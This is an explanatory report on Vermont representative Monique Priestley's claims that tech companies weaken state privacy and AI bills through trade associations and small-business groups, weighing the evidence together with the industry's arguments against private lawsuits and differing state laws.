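# Monique Priestley on tech industry lobbying of state legislatures

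## Who is Monique Priestley, and which Vermont bills were lobbied over?

Monique Priestley is a Democratic member of the Vermont House of Representatives from Bradford. She works mainly on consumer protection, data privacy and artificial intelligence. Since 2024 she has argued that technology companies kill or weaken state bills on those subjects by working through trade associations and local business groups. Companies fund trade associations to lobby for their shared interests, so that no single company has to lobby under its own name. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, for example, lobbies on state privacy bills for technology, telecom, retail and other companies.

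Her accusation arose from what happened to one bill, H.121, which Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed in June 2024. H.121 would have given Vermont a comprehensive privacy law, one that gives consumers general rights over their personal data and imposes duties on most large businesses that hold it. Vermont did not get such a law until June 2026.

### Her career in office

Priestley first won election to the Vermont House in 2022 and took her seat in January 2023. In *Monique Priestley*, a profile for a group that trains Democratic women to run for office, Warn (2024) writes that Priestley's district, Orange-2, covers Bradford, Fairlee and West Fairlee. She is clerk of the House Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, which handles most consumer and technology bills, and vice chair of the joint committee that oversees the state's own information technology.

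Priestley worked in technology before entering politics. Her biography on the Vermont Legislature's *Representative Monique Priestley* page lists 24 years in technology roles, including director of digital at CampusCE, an education software company in Seattle. (She put the figure at 22 years in a 2026 candidate survey.) In 2017 she founded The Space On Main, a nonprofit shared workspace in Bradford, and she now works as a consultant on technology and economic development. She is therefore a small-business owner herself, which is relevant because much of the argument against her bills has been that they might harm small firms.

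Priestley also sits on the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, cybersecurity and privacy, and co-chairs a national AI policy task force for Future Caucus, an organisation of younger lawmakers. In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington group that campaigns for strict privacy laws, gave her its national Champion of Freedom award. In Vermont she leads People vs Big Tech, a campaign and series of town halls, with the Vermont Public Interest Research Group (VPIRG) and other allies. She is a party to this dispute and has never claimed to be neutral.

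In 2026 Priestley ran for the Orange District's only state Senate seat. Scott had appointed John Benson, a Republican from Brookfield, to the seat after Senator Larry Hart resigned. Priestley won the Democratic primary on August 11 with 64% of the vote to 25.5% for Rose Lucenti of Randolph, Valley News (2026) reported. She then ran in November as a Democrat and Progressive. In a survey published in Valley News' *Benson and Priestley seek Orange District Senate seat* (2026), she put the economy first, meaning housing, property taxes and healthcare, but also promised to keep pushing to rein in Big Tech. Benson did not respond.

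Priestley won the Orange County Senate seat. On election night, the Vermont Political Observer, a blog with a liberal viewpoint, reported in *Still Liveblogging Election Night in Vermont* (2026) that she was far ahead with 11% of the vote in, and called the race one of the year's more expensive Senate campaigns. The next day, *Vermont Democrats make major Statehouse gains amid nationwide ‘blue wave’* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) listed the seat among those that Democrats had flipped. Her win is weak evidence of voters' views on technology policy, because *Democrats gain across Upper Valley* (Baker and O'Grady, 2026) reported Democratic gains all over the region, and a candidate with no interest in data privacy might well have won too. Her House term runs until January 6, 2027, according to BallotReady's *Monique Priestley*, so in December 2026 she is still a representative as well as a senator-elect.

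### How a part-time legislature handles a technical bill

Vermont's 150 representatives and 30 senators normally meet from January until May or June. Many hold other jobs, and individual members generally have no aides. Laura Sibilia (2026), in *Statement on the 2026 Election Results*, told her constituents in and around Dover that she has no staff and works full time in addition to serving as their representative.

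A bill on a technical subject therefore depends heavily on people who are not legislators. Lawyers in Legislative Counsel, a nonpartisan office, turn a member's idea into statutory language. The bill then goes to a committee, whose members hear witnesses and rewrite the text before the full House votes. The Senate repeats the process with its own committees, and if the two chambers pass different versions, they have to negotiate a common text.

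Witnesses matter a good deal under this arrangement. A legislator with another job may first encounter the definition of "personal data" in a hearing, while the lobbyist there may have argued over it in a dozen other state capitals and can readily explain what changing a word would do. National privacy groups can supply the same kind of expertise for the other side, and Priestley's out-of-state networks give her some of the help a staff would. None of this is improper, but whoever brings a drafted text has an advantage they would not have in a legislature with a large professional staff.

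Two rules of procedure also affected what happened. Vermont's legislature works in two-year terms, so a bill left unfinished in the first year carries over to the second. If it is still unfinished when the term ends, it lapses and a member must introduce it again. To override a governor's veto, each chamber needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

### H.121 and the 2024 veto

H.121 combined the comprehensive privacy law with tighter rules on data brokers, the companies that trade in information about people who are not their customers. It also included a "Kids Code", a set of design and privacy duties for online services that children are likely to use.

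The privacy part included data minimization, a rule that a business may collect or use only the personal data it needs for a stated or expected purpose. A flashlight app, for example, could not collect its users' contact lists. The privacy part also gave extra protection to sensitive data, which included health, precise location, biometric and sexual-orientation data. An example would be a phone's record of its owner's visits to an addiction clinic.

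Most of the controversy was about enforcement. Privacy laws in other states generally leave enforcement to the attorney general. H.121 added a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company for breaking the law. A woman whose period-tracking app sold her health records without consent could take the company to court herself, even if the attorney general did not act. Under the final text, people could sue only data brokers and businesses that handled the data of at least 100,000 consumers, and only over sensitive data and health data. The provision was to expire after two years unless the legislature renewed it.

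The legislature passed H.121 in May 2024. Scott vetoed it on June 13, and his veto message gave three reasons.

He objected first to the private right of action, which he said would make Vermont a "national outlier" and "more hostile than any other state to ...". He accepted that the provision was narrow, but thought it would still hurt mid-sized employers and said it was already frightening small ones. "Outlier" was a fair description of how the provision compared with other states' laws, since no other comprehensive state privacy law went as far, and California's let individuals sue only over data breaches. But some narrower statutes already allowed private suits, including an Illinois law that had let people sue over the misuse of biometric data since 2008.

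His second objection was to the Kids Code. A federal court had blocked a similar California law as a likely violation of the First Amendment, and Scott wanted Vermont to wait for that case to be decided before inviting an expensive lawsuit. That August, the appeals court left part of the California law blocked and sent the rest back to the lower court. Scott's third objection was that the bill was too complex. He argued that its definitions were broader than other states' and different from them, and would burden small and mid-sized Vermont businesses with costs that their competitors elsewhere did not have.

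Scott recommended that Vermont instead adopt Connecticut's 2022 privacy law, which New Hampshire had largely copied. He argued that regional consistency would be good for consumers and the economy. Business groups asked for the same law, and the "Connecticut model" became the standing alternative to Priestley's approach.

Both chambers took up the veto on June 17. The House voted 128–17 to override, 31 votes more than it needed. The Senate, which had passed the bill the month before, voted 14–15, six votes short of two-thirds and one short of a simple majority.

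The votes on Scott's veto crossed party lines in both chambers. Republicans held well over 30 seats in the House, so a dozen or more of them must have voted against their own governor. They held only seven in the Senate, so at least eight of the 15 votes to sustain the veto came from Democrats or Progressives. Priestley's account of industry lobbying starts from the question of why those senators let the bill die. The Senate's party balance also matters for her next job. According to VPIRG's director in *Last night's winners and losers in Vermont* (Burns, 2026), Democrats and Progressives will hold 21 Senate seats in 2027, up from 17. That is enough to override a veto without Republican votes, but they also had enough in June 2024, when the Senate sustained the veto.

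### The package comes apart in 2025

When a new two-year term began in January 2025, legislators split H.121 into separate bills. The Kids Code became S.69. Scott had objected to the earlier version a year before, but he signed this one in June 2025 as Act 63.

Competing bills proposed general privacy rules. H.208 in the House and S.71 in the Senate were stronger than S.93, another Senate bill. None became law that year. The legislature held S.71 over to 2026, and it became law on June 16 as Act 145.

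The split separated the Kids Code, which had the broadest appeal, from the privacy bills, which businesses fought hardest. The Kids Code could now pass on its own, but the privacy bills lost whatever votes it had been bringing them.

### The AI bills and other technology bills

During the privacy fight, Priestley also introduced bills to regulate AI. In 2024 she sponsored H.710, on "high-risk" systems, and H.711, on "inherently dangerous" ones. In state AI bills, "high-risk" usually refers to software that helps decide things like who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The duties fall on both the developer that builds the system and the deployer, the business that uses it. H.711 would have created oversight and liability standards for developers and deployers. Both bills lapsed when the legislative term ended. In 2025 she returned to both subjects with H.340, on automated decision systems,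 and H.341, which kept the phrase "inherently dangerous".

She also filed narrower bills, including three on February 26, 2025, according to LegiPlex's legislative tracker, *Monique Priestley 2025-2026 Regular Session*. One would have restricted the use of AI to affect the price and availability of rental housing, another dealt with digital advertising brokers, and the third dealt with the disclosure of transactions in personal information. A second tracker, Bill Sponsor's *Monique Priestley*, shows which bills under her name had advanced by late May 2026.

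| Bill | Subject | Priestley's role | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.710 (2024) | High-risk AI systems | Sponsor | Lapsed in 2024 |
| H.711 (2024) | "Inherently dangerous" AI systems | Sponsor | Lapsed in 2024 |
| H.340 (2025) | Automated decision systems | Sponsor | Introduced in 2025 |
| H.341 (2025) | "Inherently dangerous" AI systems | Sponsor | Introduced in 2025 |
| H.389 (2025) | AI in rental housing prices and availability | Sponsor | Introduced February 26, 2025 |
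| H.390 (2025) | Digital advertising brokers | Sponsor | Introduced February 26, 2025 |
| H.391 (2025) | Disclosure of transactions in personal information | Sponsor | Introduced February 26, 2025 |
| H.211 | Data brokers and personal information | Sponsor | Passed the House by May 29, 2026 |
| H.639 | Genetic data privacy | Cosponsor | Became law by May 29, 2026 |
| H.686 | Identification of certain lobbying advertisements | Cosponsor | Passed the House by May 29, 2026 |

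The bills that got furthest deal with data or lobbying, and none regulates AI systems themselves. H.639 covers one kind of sensitive data. H.686 most closely matches her complaint about the industry because it would widen the rules on who must put their name on a lobbying advertisement.

The AI bill that drew the most attention at the 2026 election was H.727, which would have put conditions on AI data centers. It had support from both parties, and only three senators opposed it, but Scott vetoed it and enough House Republicans voted to sustain the veto. Burns, whose group favoured the bill, pointed out that a dozen of those Republicans lost their seats in November, and that Scott had endorsed a moratorium on data centers in October. The defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought about data centers, because Republicans did badly everywhere that night. Burns does not mention Priestley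 in connection with H.727, and it is more accurate to associate her with the bills in the table.

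## How does she say tech lobbying works, and what evidence supports her?

Priestley gave her fullest account in *Big Tech Tried to Kill My State's Privacy Bill*, an op-ed published on the website Tech Policy Press on May 31, 2024, while H.121 was on its way to Scott's desk. She wrote that companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon first try to stop a strong privacy bill by slowing it down. If it keeps moving, they press lawmakers to remove its main provisions, so that the law that passes sounds good but changes little. She said the companies seldom do this in their own names. Lawmakers instead hear from trade associations and groups that speak for small businesses, and they hear that tech companies may stop doing business in the state.

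Much of the evidence comes from a hearing Priestley arranged. On April 26, 2024, her committee questioned five current and former legislators about their own privacy bills: Maggie O'Neil of Maine, Sara Love of Maryland, Collin Walke of Oklahoma, Whitney Westerfield of Kentucky and Daniel Zolnikov of Montana. Lennett (2024) published a transcript in *In the Trenches with State Policymakers Working to Pass Data Privacy Laws*. Westerfield and Zolnikov are Republicans and the others are Democrats, so party loyalty does not explain why they agreed. But they were not a neutral sample, because each had sponsored a privacy bill, Priestley had approached several of them after reading press articles about their fights with lobbyists, and no opponent of their bills testified.

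In *Laboratories of Capture*, Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland (2026) studied privacy bills in seven states, not including Vermont, for Issue One, a Washington group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. They read bill texts, watched recordings of hearings and compared companies' lobbying before and after a privacy bill appeared. The comparison is rough because, outside Maine, their spending totals do not separate privacy from other lobbying, and Utah does not publish spending at all. Issue One also recommends that privacy laws include data minimization and a private right of action, as Priestley does. The study and the hearing are not fully independent, because both cover the Maine and Montana bills.

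### Slow the bill, then hollow it out

The dates in Vermont fit Priestley's account. The House passed H.121 unanimously in March 2024. Priestley said after the veto, on "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast, that lobbyists had already told House members they were giving up on the House and would try the Senate. On April 24 the Senate passed a version without the private right of action. She said the bill's backers combined it with the Kids Code, which senators wanted, for fear that the Senate would otherwise let time run out on the privacy part. The two chambers then agreed on the final text's narrower right to sue.

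Dates cannot show why senators changed the bill, though, and Kesha Ram Hinsdale, the Democratic senator who introduced the April amendments, gave a different reason. She told POLITICO that she was "trying to operate in reality, not with conspiracy theories". She said it was vital to hear from local businesses, and cited Jim Hall, chief executive of the Vermont Country Store, who had told senators that a lawsuit under a California labelling law over lead warnings on licorice cost his company $100,000. POLITICO's story, which Common Dreams republished as *Vermont's data privacy law sparks state lawmaker alliance against tech lobbyists* (2024), also noted that Ram Hinsdale had not watched Priestley's hearing.

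Priestley says lobbying "flipped" seven senators before the vote on Scott's veto. This is hard to check because, by her own account, the Senate had passed the final bill on a voice vote, which leaves no record of who supported it. She also said that people called her the night before the veto vote and offered to bring the senators back if she gave up the private right of action, and that she refused. If the calls went as she described, someone outside the Senate thought they could deliver votes, but she did not name the callers, and the story rests on her word.

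The 2025 session offers a better-documented case of hollowing out. S.71 started with data minimization and a private right of action. VTDigger reported that a Senate committee lacked the votes for that version and replaced its text with that of S.93, the weaker bill that the Vermont Chamber of Commerce preferred. Both the industry and its opponents will delay a bill when they expect a better result later. Priestley's own committee then held S.71 over to 2026 because its members could not get the compromise they wanted and hoped to win over small businesses during the summer.

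The out-of-state witnesses described both tactics. Walke said a tech company in Oklahoma lied to the floor leader to gain time and hired about 30 more lobbyists to work against his bill. The bill passed the Oklahoma House by large majorities in two separate years and died in the state Senate each time. Westerfield said the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce and one member of Senate leadership held up his bill while the industry found a House member to sponsor a version close to Virginia's law, and that version then passed easily.

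Virginia's 2021 law became the industry's usual template. Zeng and colleagues report that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the text and gave it to the bill's sponsor. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Love described how requests for amendments can wear a sponsor down. She received 97 before she introduced her Maryland bill, and accepted 32. When she asked one trade association for its top three, the three items had so many subsections that they came to about 40. Priestley said she had experienced the same thing in Vermont, and that the volume had made her wonder whether she was the one who was wrong. But both legislators found some requests reasonable, and Love accepted language that helped Maryland's biotech companies. A long list of amendments is therefore poor evidence of bad faith unless one knows what they were.

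But Westerfield said the industry's lawyers rejected even a limited private right of action. He offered to let people sue only for a court order, with no money damages, and only after a warning letter from the attorney general had failed. O'Neil gave a possible reason for the companies' resistance. She said lawsuits under Illinois's biometric law had changed what Facebook and Clearview AI did, while she knew of hardly any cases in two other states whose biometric laws did not let individuals sue.

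Zolnikov's testimony is the hardest evidence to dismiss. He had based his Montana bill on Connecticut's law, and a trade association persuaded him to accept changes he understood to be technical. One removed a requirement that companies honour a browser setting for refusing data sales on every website at once. Another gave companies a permanent right to fix a violation before facing a penalty. He then watched a Maryland hearing at which the same organisations asked for the Connecticut model. Zeng and colleagues identify the lobbyist in both states as Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition (SPSC). Zolnikov had the original provisions put back, and the bill passed both chambers without a no vote.

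Montana also shows that lobbying can fail, as it did in Maryland, where Love kept data minimization. Whether a law counts as "weak" in this dispute depends on what it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues describe Connecticut's law as close to Virginia's in discussing Connecticut, but as the stronger option in discussing Montana. Both descriptions are defensible because the alternative offered to Montana was even weaker.

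### Speak through trade associations

The evidence for Priestley is strong here. O'Neil said she very rarely heard directly from Facebook, Google or Amazon, and that TechNet and the SPSC lobbied for them. In Maryland, a senator looked up the members of the associations that had come to testify and found that Amazon, Google and Meta belonged to all of them. Love said Amazon and Google came forward themselves only much later. She thought lobbying through associations let a few companies ask for the same thing several times under different names.

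The pattern has exceptions. Zeng and colleagues found that in Alaska, a Microsoft policy director testified for an entire committee meeting and gave a 30-minute presentation on data privacy. In Maine, a Meta lobbyist worked with a senator on the first draft of the bill that competed with O'Neil's. Priestley herself said on the podcast that local lobbyists for Google, Amazon and Meta had worked on H.121, so her op-ed is less accurate about who is present at the statehouse than about who speaks in public.

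She has also said that a single person or organisation supplied talking points to the Vermont groups, and that several conversations had since confirmed it. She named neither the source nor the people who confirmed it. Stephanie Jerome, then vice chair of the committee, had noticed that several organisations asked the same questions in the same words. That suggests a common script, though groups that dislike the same clause will often make similar arguments without one.

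*The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, a briefing the advocacy group Color of Change wrote to influence Massachusetts lawmakers, goes further and says that the SPSC coordinated with Vermont's chamber of commerce, its retailers and grocers, and its ski areas. The briefing cites Lennett's account of Priestley's hearing and a report from PIRG, a consumer group that backed H.121. It is hosted on the website of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which O'Neil had turned to for guidance on her Maine bill. EPIC's *State Lawmakers Testify about Industry Influence on Privacy Bills in Vermont Hearing* (2024) says that the group supported H.121 and testified for the Maine and Maryland bills. Several of the publications that seem to corroborate one another draw on the same few people, though this does not make their claims false.

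### Put small businesses in front

Priestley's most specific accusation in the op-ed is against the Connected Commerce Council (C3), which says it represents small businesses. She wrote that Big Tech bankrolls the group and that it once padded its membership with businesses that said they had never heard of it. To support the funding claim, she linked to a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group.

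She is right about the funding. C3 lists Google and Amazon as funders and partners, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025). C3's executive director, Rob Retzlaff, has said that tech companies' money helps pay for its research, courses and webinars.

The membership claim comes from POLITICO's March 2022 article *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members*. C3 was then lobbying against federal antitrust bills and had published a directory of about 5,000 member businesses. POLITICO contacted 70 of them, and 61 said they were not members. Many did not know the group. One owner remembered signing up for what looked like a webinar.

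Retzlaff replied that every business in the directory had agreed to terms stating that C3 would list it as a member. He said that C3 had about 16,000 members, that membership was free and that "the barrier is very low". C3 had taken the directory down to update it, he said. He also asked whether anyone in Congress would consult small businesses about antitrust law if groups like his did not exist. C3 put POLITICO in touch with owners who had lobbied with it willingly. One of them, a popcorn seller in Illinois, was sorry that Amazon and Google paid for the group but said that small businesses could not fund such work themselves.

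Calling the membership list "inflated" is fair, because it includes people who thought they were signing up for a webinar. But POLITICO did not say how it chose the 70, so the 61 refusals do not give a reliable rate for the whole directory.

There is less evidence of what C3 did in Vermont. Priestley told the April 2024 hearing that C3 had held a webinar about the bill for small businesses that week, and that she thought it was working with chambers of commerce. State records show C3 had lobbyists in Montpelier in 2025.

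A California case shows the method in more detail. In April 2025 Google emailed small-business owners urging them to sign a petition against a bill that would require browsers to offer a setting that lets users refuse data sharing. The petition carried C3's name, and Google had taken no public position on the bill. Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the bill, learned of the emails from a reporter and said his office had received no signatures, so the campaign may not have achieved much. C3 responded to The Markup by citing owners who feared the bill would make it harder to advertise and find customers.

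It is harder to tell whether large local companies with trusted names are working with the tech industry. O'Neil said that the outdoor retailer L.L. Bean attended every meeting on her bill and raised concerns that its text already addressed. She suspected a partnership with the tech industry that she "couldn't quite put [her] finger on". L.L. Bean denied any coordination and sent the Vermont committee a letter disputing her account.

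Priestley then asked O'Neil about a possible connection. A Vermont chief executive who had worked at L.L. Bean for 27 years, Priestley said, chaired the American Catalog Mailers Association, whose website described a "war chest" for fighting state privacy laws. O'Neil had not known about it. The executive was evidently Hall, whom POLITICO identified as the association's chair under its newer name, the American Commerce Marketing Association. Priestley added that the association had worked on lawsuits with NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta. That links the two lobbies, but it does not show that Hall got his arguments from a tech company. He told POLITICO that he had not discussed privacy rules with Big Tech, and a catalogue retailer has its own reasons to dislike limits on customer data.

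Michael Marcotte, the Republican who chaired the committee, was undecided about the private right of action until he heard Westerfield at the hearing. He began to wonder whether Hall was speaking for his store or for his association, and in May he used the testimony to persuade senators to accept the compromise. A year later, in Connecticut Public's *Data privacy bill stalls in Montpelier* (2025), he accused lobbyists for Google, Meta and Amazon of "fearmongering" among Vermont businesses and said that Big Tech was "driving the bus". Marcotte is a more persuasive witness than Priestley's usual allies because he owns a small business and belongs to the governor's party. But the same report described ski areas and healthcare groups that had their own objections.

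The evidence on whether the bills threatened small businesses is mixed. Love used to ask worried colleagues to name a small business in their district that processed the data of more than 35,000 customers, not counting payments, and she says they could not. O'Neil found that a local chamber calmed down after she went through the text with its members and showed them they could still advertise on Facebook. But Walke warned the committee that differing state laws are "a real pain point". He was advising a nonprofit that was exempt in California but covered in Colorado, and he called its compliance costs astronomical. His concession deserves some weight because he favoured strong laws.

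### Warn that companies will leave

In the op-ed, Priestley mentions warnings that H.121 would "break the internet" and threats that tech companies would stop doing business in Vermont, but she does not say who made them. In the published transcript, none of the five witnesses describes a threat to leave. They report milder objections. Local businesses in Maine feared losing their advertising tools, and a House leader in Kentucky complained that Westerfield's bill would make the state "an island".

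This tactic has the least evidence of any on Priestley's list. The nearest parallel is in Utah, where an SPSC lobbyist told a committee that businesses had left California because of its privacy laws, according to Zeng and colleagues. The Markup also notes that Google and Meta blocked news, or threatened to, in Australia, Canada and California when governments wanted them to pay publishers. Those disputes were over payment for news, not privacy, so they make the threats Priestley describes plausible but don't confirm them.

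### How much did the lobbying cost?

In Privacy Daily's *Vermont-Proposed Daniel's Law Held to 2026, Says Bill's Author* (2025), Priestley said that privacy bills had faced the strongest lobbying anyone had seen in the Vermont legislature. On the podcast, she said the lobbying involved millions of dollars.

The best available figure is much lower. VTDigger found in the Secretary of State's records that Meta, Apple, Amazon, Google, Netflix and TikTok together spent just over $110,000 on lobbying in Vermont between January and early June 2025. That total leaves out banks, insurers, retailers and local chambers, as well as the SPSC, C3 and other trade associations, which Priestley says do most of the lobbying. It is also too broad in one respect, because it covers everything the six companies lobbied on, including the Kids Code.

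For the total to reach even two million dollars, the missing groups would have to have spent about 17 times as much as the six companies. Spending in Maine suggests this is unlikely. Zeng and colleagues found that the SPSC spent about $44,000 there over seven months in which it reported lobbying only on the two competing privacy bills, and that Meta spent $20,400 over four months. Priestley was speaking about 2024 and may also have been counting national campaigns, but the Vermont records do not support her figure. There appears to be no comparable published total for 2026.

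In a small legislature, a modest sum can pay for a lot of meetings, so spending can understate the intensity of lobbying. O'Neil's bill in Maine generated 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, including the state budget. This count supports what O'Neil and Priestley say about the intensity of lobbying better than any of the spending figures do. Vermont has no equivalent published count by bill.

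Some lobbying also does not appear in ordinary reports. Love said that opponents of her bill bought television advertisements, including one during the Baltimore Orioles' opening game. VPIRG said Vermont's rules on such advertising had a loophole. H.686, which both chambers passed in 2026, would close it by requiring groups to report lobbying advertisements whenever they run. VPIRG's example of a group that had used the loophole was Americans for Prosperity, which is a conservative organisation and not a tech lobby.

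### AI bills and federal preemption

In her *Letter of Response* (2026) to colleagues, Priestley accuses the companies that fought privacy laws of now lobbying against accountability for AI too. On the podcast, she said she had talked to the sponsors of AI bills in Colorado and Connecticut, and the lobbying on those bills sounded ten times harder than on privacy. This is a second-hand impression from two sponsors, and she gave no figures.

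Vermont's record on AI is much thinner than its record on privacy. In January 2026 Priestley introduced a bill on the liability of AI developers and deployers, and the Vermont Legislature's page for *H.792* (2026) lists no action after its referral to her committee. The same is true of *An act relating to chatbot disclosure requirements* (2026). Most bills stall in committee, and these two did so before any public fight that could show who opposed them. A narrower bill she cosponsored, on the use of AI in mental health services, had passed the House by late May, according to Bill Sponsor.

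She also said on the podcast that an outside organisation had "basically drafted" her 2024 AI liability bill. Part-time legislators need help from someone, so critics of industry-written privacy laws have a better argument for disclosure than against outside drafting in principle. Zeng and colleagues recommend that committees say who supplied a bill's text.

Her larger worry is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. When she began work on privacy, she thought a federal law made the most sense, but by the time of the podcast she was "terrified" that a weak one would cancel stronger state laws. She believes that the more states adopt weak laws, the weaker the federal law will be. At least one lobbyist, the SPSC's representative in Utah, has described a similar sequence, telling legislators that he hoped other states, and eventually Congress, would adopt the Utah model.

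In May 2025, a budget bill in the US House included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The leaders of two Vermont House committees wrote a letter to the state's members of Congress opposing the ban (James, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Priestley and Marcotte both signed it.

Priestley also co-wrote a longer public letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, with legislators from six other states and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. In it, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues argue that Big Tech wanted to stop the states precisely because they had begun to act. They cite press reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and IBM were asking the federal government for national rules that would limit state laws.

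The letter disputes the main argument for preemption, that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. It argues that the two countries' models are converging anyway, and that the cost of complying is trivial for companies worth trillions. It also calls the choice between one federal law and fifty state laws a false choice, because Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the ones it would block. That last point was the strongest, since the ban as drafted would have applied even if Congress never passed any standards. The claim about costs is weaker because it considers only the largest companies, while much of the fight in Vermont has been over smaller ones.

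The US Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but a similar proposal followed. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported that in June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

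## How do trade associations and Vermont businesses answer?

Priestley's opponents argue that her bills are bad policy, which could be true even if she is right about who paid for the lobbying. They also argue that her account of the lobbying is wrong, because Vermont employers have their own reasons to object.

### Lawsuits that reward lawyers

The industry objected most to the private right of action, which would let people sue companies for breaking the law. Gilrein (2024), in *Comments on Draft 7.1*, wrote for the trade association TechNet that privacy law is complex enough for even a well-meaning company to break it occasionally. Kingman (2024), in *Comments on Draft 7.1*, wrote for the SPSC that lawyers would file class actions over such mistakes on behalf of everyone affected. The company would then have to search its records and hand over documents, which is expensive, while the plaintiffs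 would have very little to hand over. Kingman put the average cost of defending one of these cases at $500,000. He argued that even a company that has obeyed the law may therefore pay to settle, and that most of the money goes to lawyers.

Both men used Illinois as their example. Its 2008 biometric law requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Kingman counted more than 1,000 class actions in five years, and Gilrein cited 300 to 400 lawsuits a year. Kingman said some companies had stopped offering services in Illinois, including fraud prevention.

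These figures show that the law produced many lawsuits, but not how many were baseless. Gilrein took his figures from Littler, a law firm that represents employers, and Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group. Kingman also cited a federal study of 562 class actions. In 87% of the resolved cases, people covered by the suit who had not brought it themselves got nothing. But that includes cases that courts dismissed, and lawyers who work for a share of the winnings earn nothing from those either.

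Illinois is also an imperfect comparison. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that every scan of the same finger could count as a new violation, which made the potential damages very large. The state changed that rule in August 2024. H.121's final text limited private lawsuits to data brokers and large holders of data.

The trade associations that asked Scott for a veto hardly acknowledged those limits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association warned in its *Veto Request Letter for VT H.121* (2024) that the cost of lawsuits would fall hardest on small businesses and startups. The American Advertising Federation and four other advertising associations wrote in their *Veto Request* (2024) that legal costs could cause "businesses of all sizes to decline to operate in the state". This is a written example of the warning Priestley described in her op-ed, although the associations presented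 it as a prediction and not a threat.

The Vermont Country Store's experience is better evidence of what worries a local firm. In *Testimony of Jim Hall, President & CEO, The Vermont Country Store*, Hall (2025) told senators that the company keeps receiving demand letters under other states' labelling and tax laws, all seeking settlements. In the California labelling case that cost the store $100,000, it had sold only $2,000 worth of the product, according to the Vermont Chamber. None of the laws Hall mentioned was a privacy law, but he feared that an ambiguously worded privacy law would attract the same kind of lawyer.

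Business groups wanted the attorney general to enforce the law instead. *Letter from Vermont Organizations on Private Right of Action* (2024), from fourteen organisations, asked legislators to give that office more resources. But the attorney general, Charity Clark, wanted the private right of action. In *Data privacy bill stalls in Montpelier* (New England Public Media), she said her office lacked the resources, and often the legal standing, to sue on behalf of residents when companies had misused their data. The extra resources would not give her office standing. Her view deserves some weight because she was arguing against having sole power to enforce the law.

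In their *Letter in Opposition to Vermont H. 211* (2026), advertising trade groups objected to provisions in Priestley's data broker bill that would allow private lawsuits and let the attorney general write rules. Such rules could settle some of the ambiguities that businesses complain about.

Priestley has responded by narrowing the provision. In her May 2026 letter to colleagues, she defended a version that let people sue only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. That threshold would have exempted the Vermont Country Store.

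### The cost of differing laws

The argument about differing state laws is that they create extra work for companies. A company that has written its notices, contracts and opt-out systems for Connecticut can reuse most of them in New Hampshire. If Vermont defines the same terms differently, the company has to pay lawyers to review everything again and may need separate systems for Vermont customers. Gilrein said TechNet would prefer a single federal law or, failing that, compatible state laws.

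CCIA gave the definition of "sale" as an example. Other states count an exchange of data as a sale if the business gets money or something else of value for it, while H.121 counted any exchange for a "commercial purpose". CCIA argued that a small shop might therefore count as selling data whenever it used an outside marketing or analytics service, and would have to let customers opt out.

The available cost figures do not measure the point in dispute. In *Data Privacy Testimony*, Sullivan and Diamond (2026) told Priestley's committee on behalf of the Vermont Chamber that a patchwork of state laws could cost American small businesses $20 billion to $23 billion a year. Their source was the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that tech companies help fund. The estimated cost averages $600 to $700 a year for each of the country's roughly 33 million small businesses,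 though some would pay far more than others.

They also cited an estimate that California's law cost medium-sized businesses an average of $100,000 to implement. Vermont firms would pay part of that under the Connecticut model too, because any privacy law costs money to implement. Neither figure shows how much more they would pay if Vermont departed from that model.

Connecticut's law has also kept changing. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports told senators in March 2025 that S.93 copied a law Connecticut had already amended and might amend again, as Privacy Daily's *Consumer Groups Urges Vermont to Pass Stronger Privacy Bill Than Other States* (2025) reported. By April 2026 Sullivan and Diamond were offering to consider adding Connecticut's updates. Priestley also argues that many companies already follow California's stricter rules everywhere. This argument answers Amazon well, but it doesn't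 answer an inn too small for California's law to cover.

At least one complaint about unusual wording was clearly useful. A March 2024 draft of H.121 protected anyone in Vermont, not only residents. Kingman and Gilrein pointed out that companies would have to track people's locations to know when they had crossed the state line, so a privacy law would lead to more surveillance. Kingman offered to help find a solution. Neither CCIA nor AAF raised the problem in their veto requests that May, which suggests legislators had dealt with it.

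### Small firms and ordinary advertising

The Chamber made its most detailed objections to a House draft of S.71 in April 2026. Sullivan and Diamond accepted that the law should cover businesses handling the data of 35,000 consumers. But the draft also covered any business that sold personal data or handled sensitive data for purposes other than payment, however few people were involved. It counted financial information and tax records as sensitive, so an accountant with a single client might have to comply.

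Under the law, a business could collect only the data it reasonably needed to provide something the customer had requested. Sullivan and Diamond said this would effectively ban retargeting, which shows a shop's advertisements elsewhere to people who have visited its website, because those visitors have not requested anything. A ski area could not give its contact list to a clothing company that wanted to offer skiers a discount. A car dealer with separate Subaru and Ford brands could not use customers' activity on one brand's site to advertise the other brand, because the draft treated browsing across differently branded sites as sensitive data.

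These burdens are real, and some are intended. A skier who gives a resort an email address to buy a lift ticket has not asked to hear from clothing companies, and data minimization is meant to prevent such sharing. The car dealer's case is more sympathetic because the same owner would hold the data throughout.

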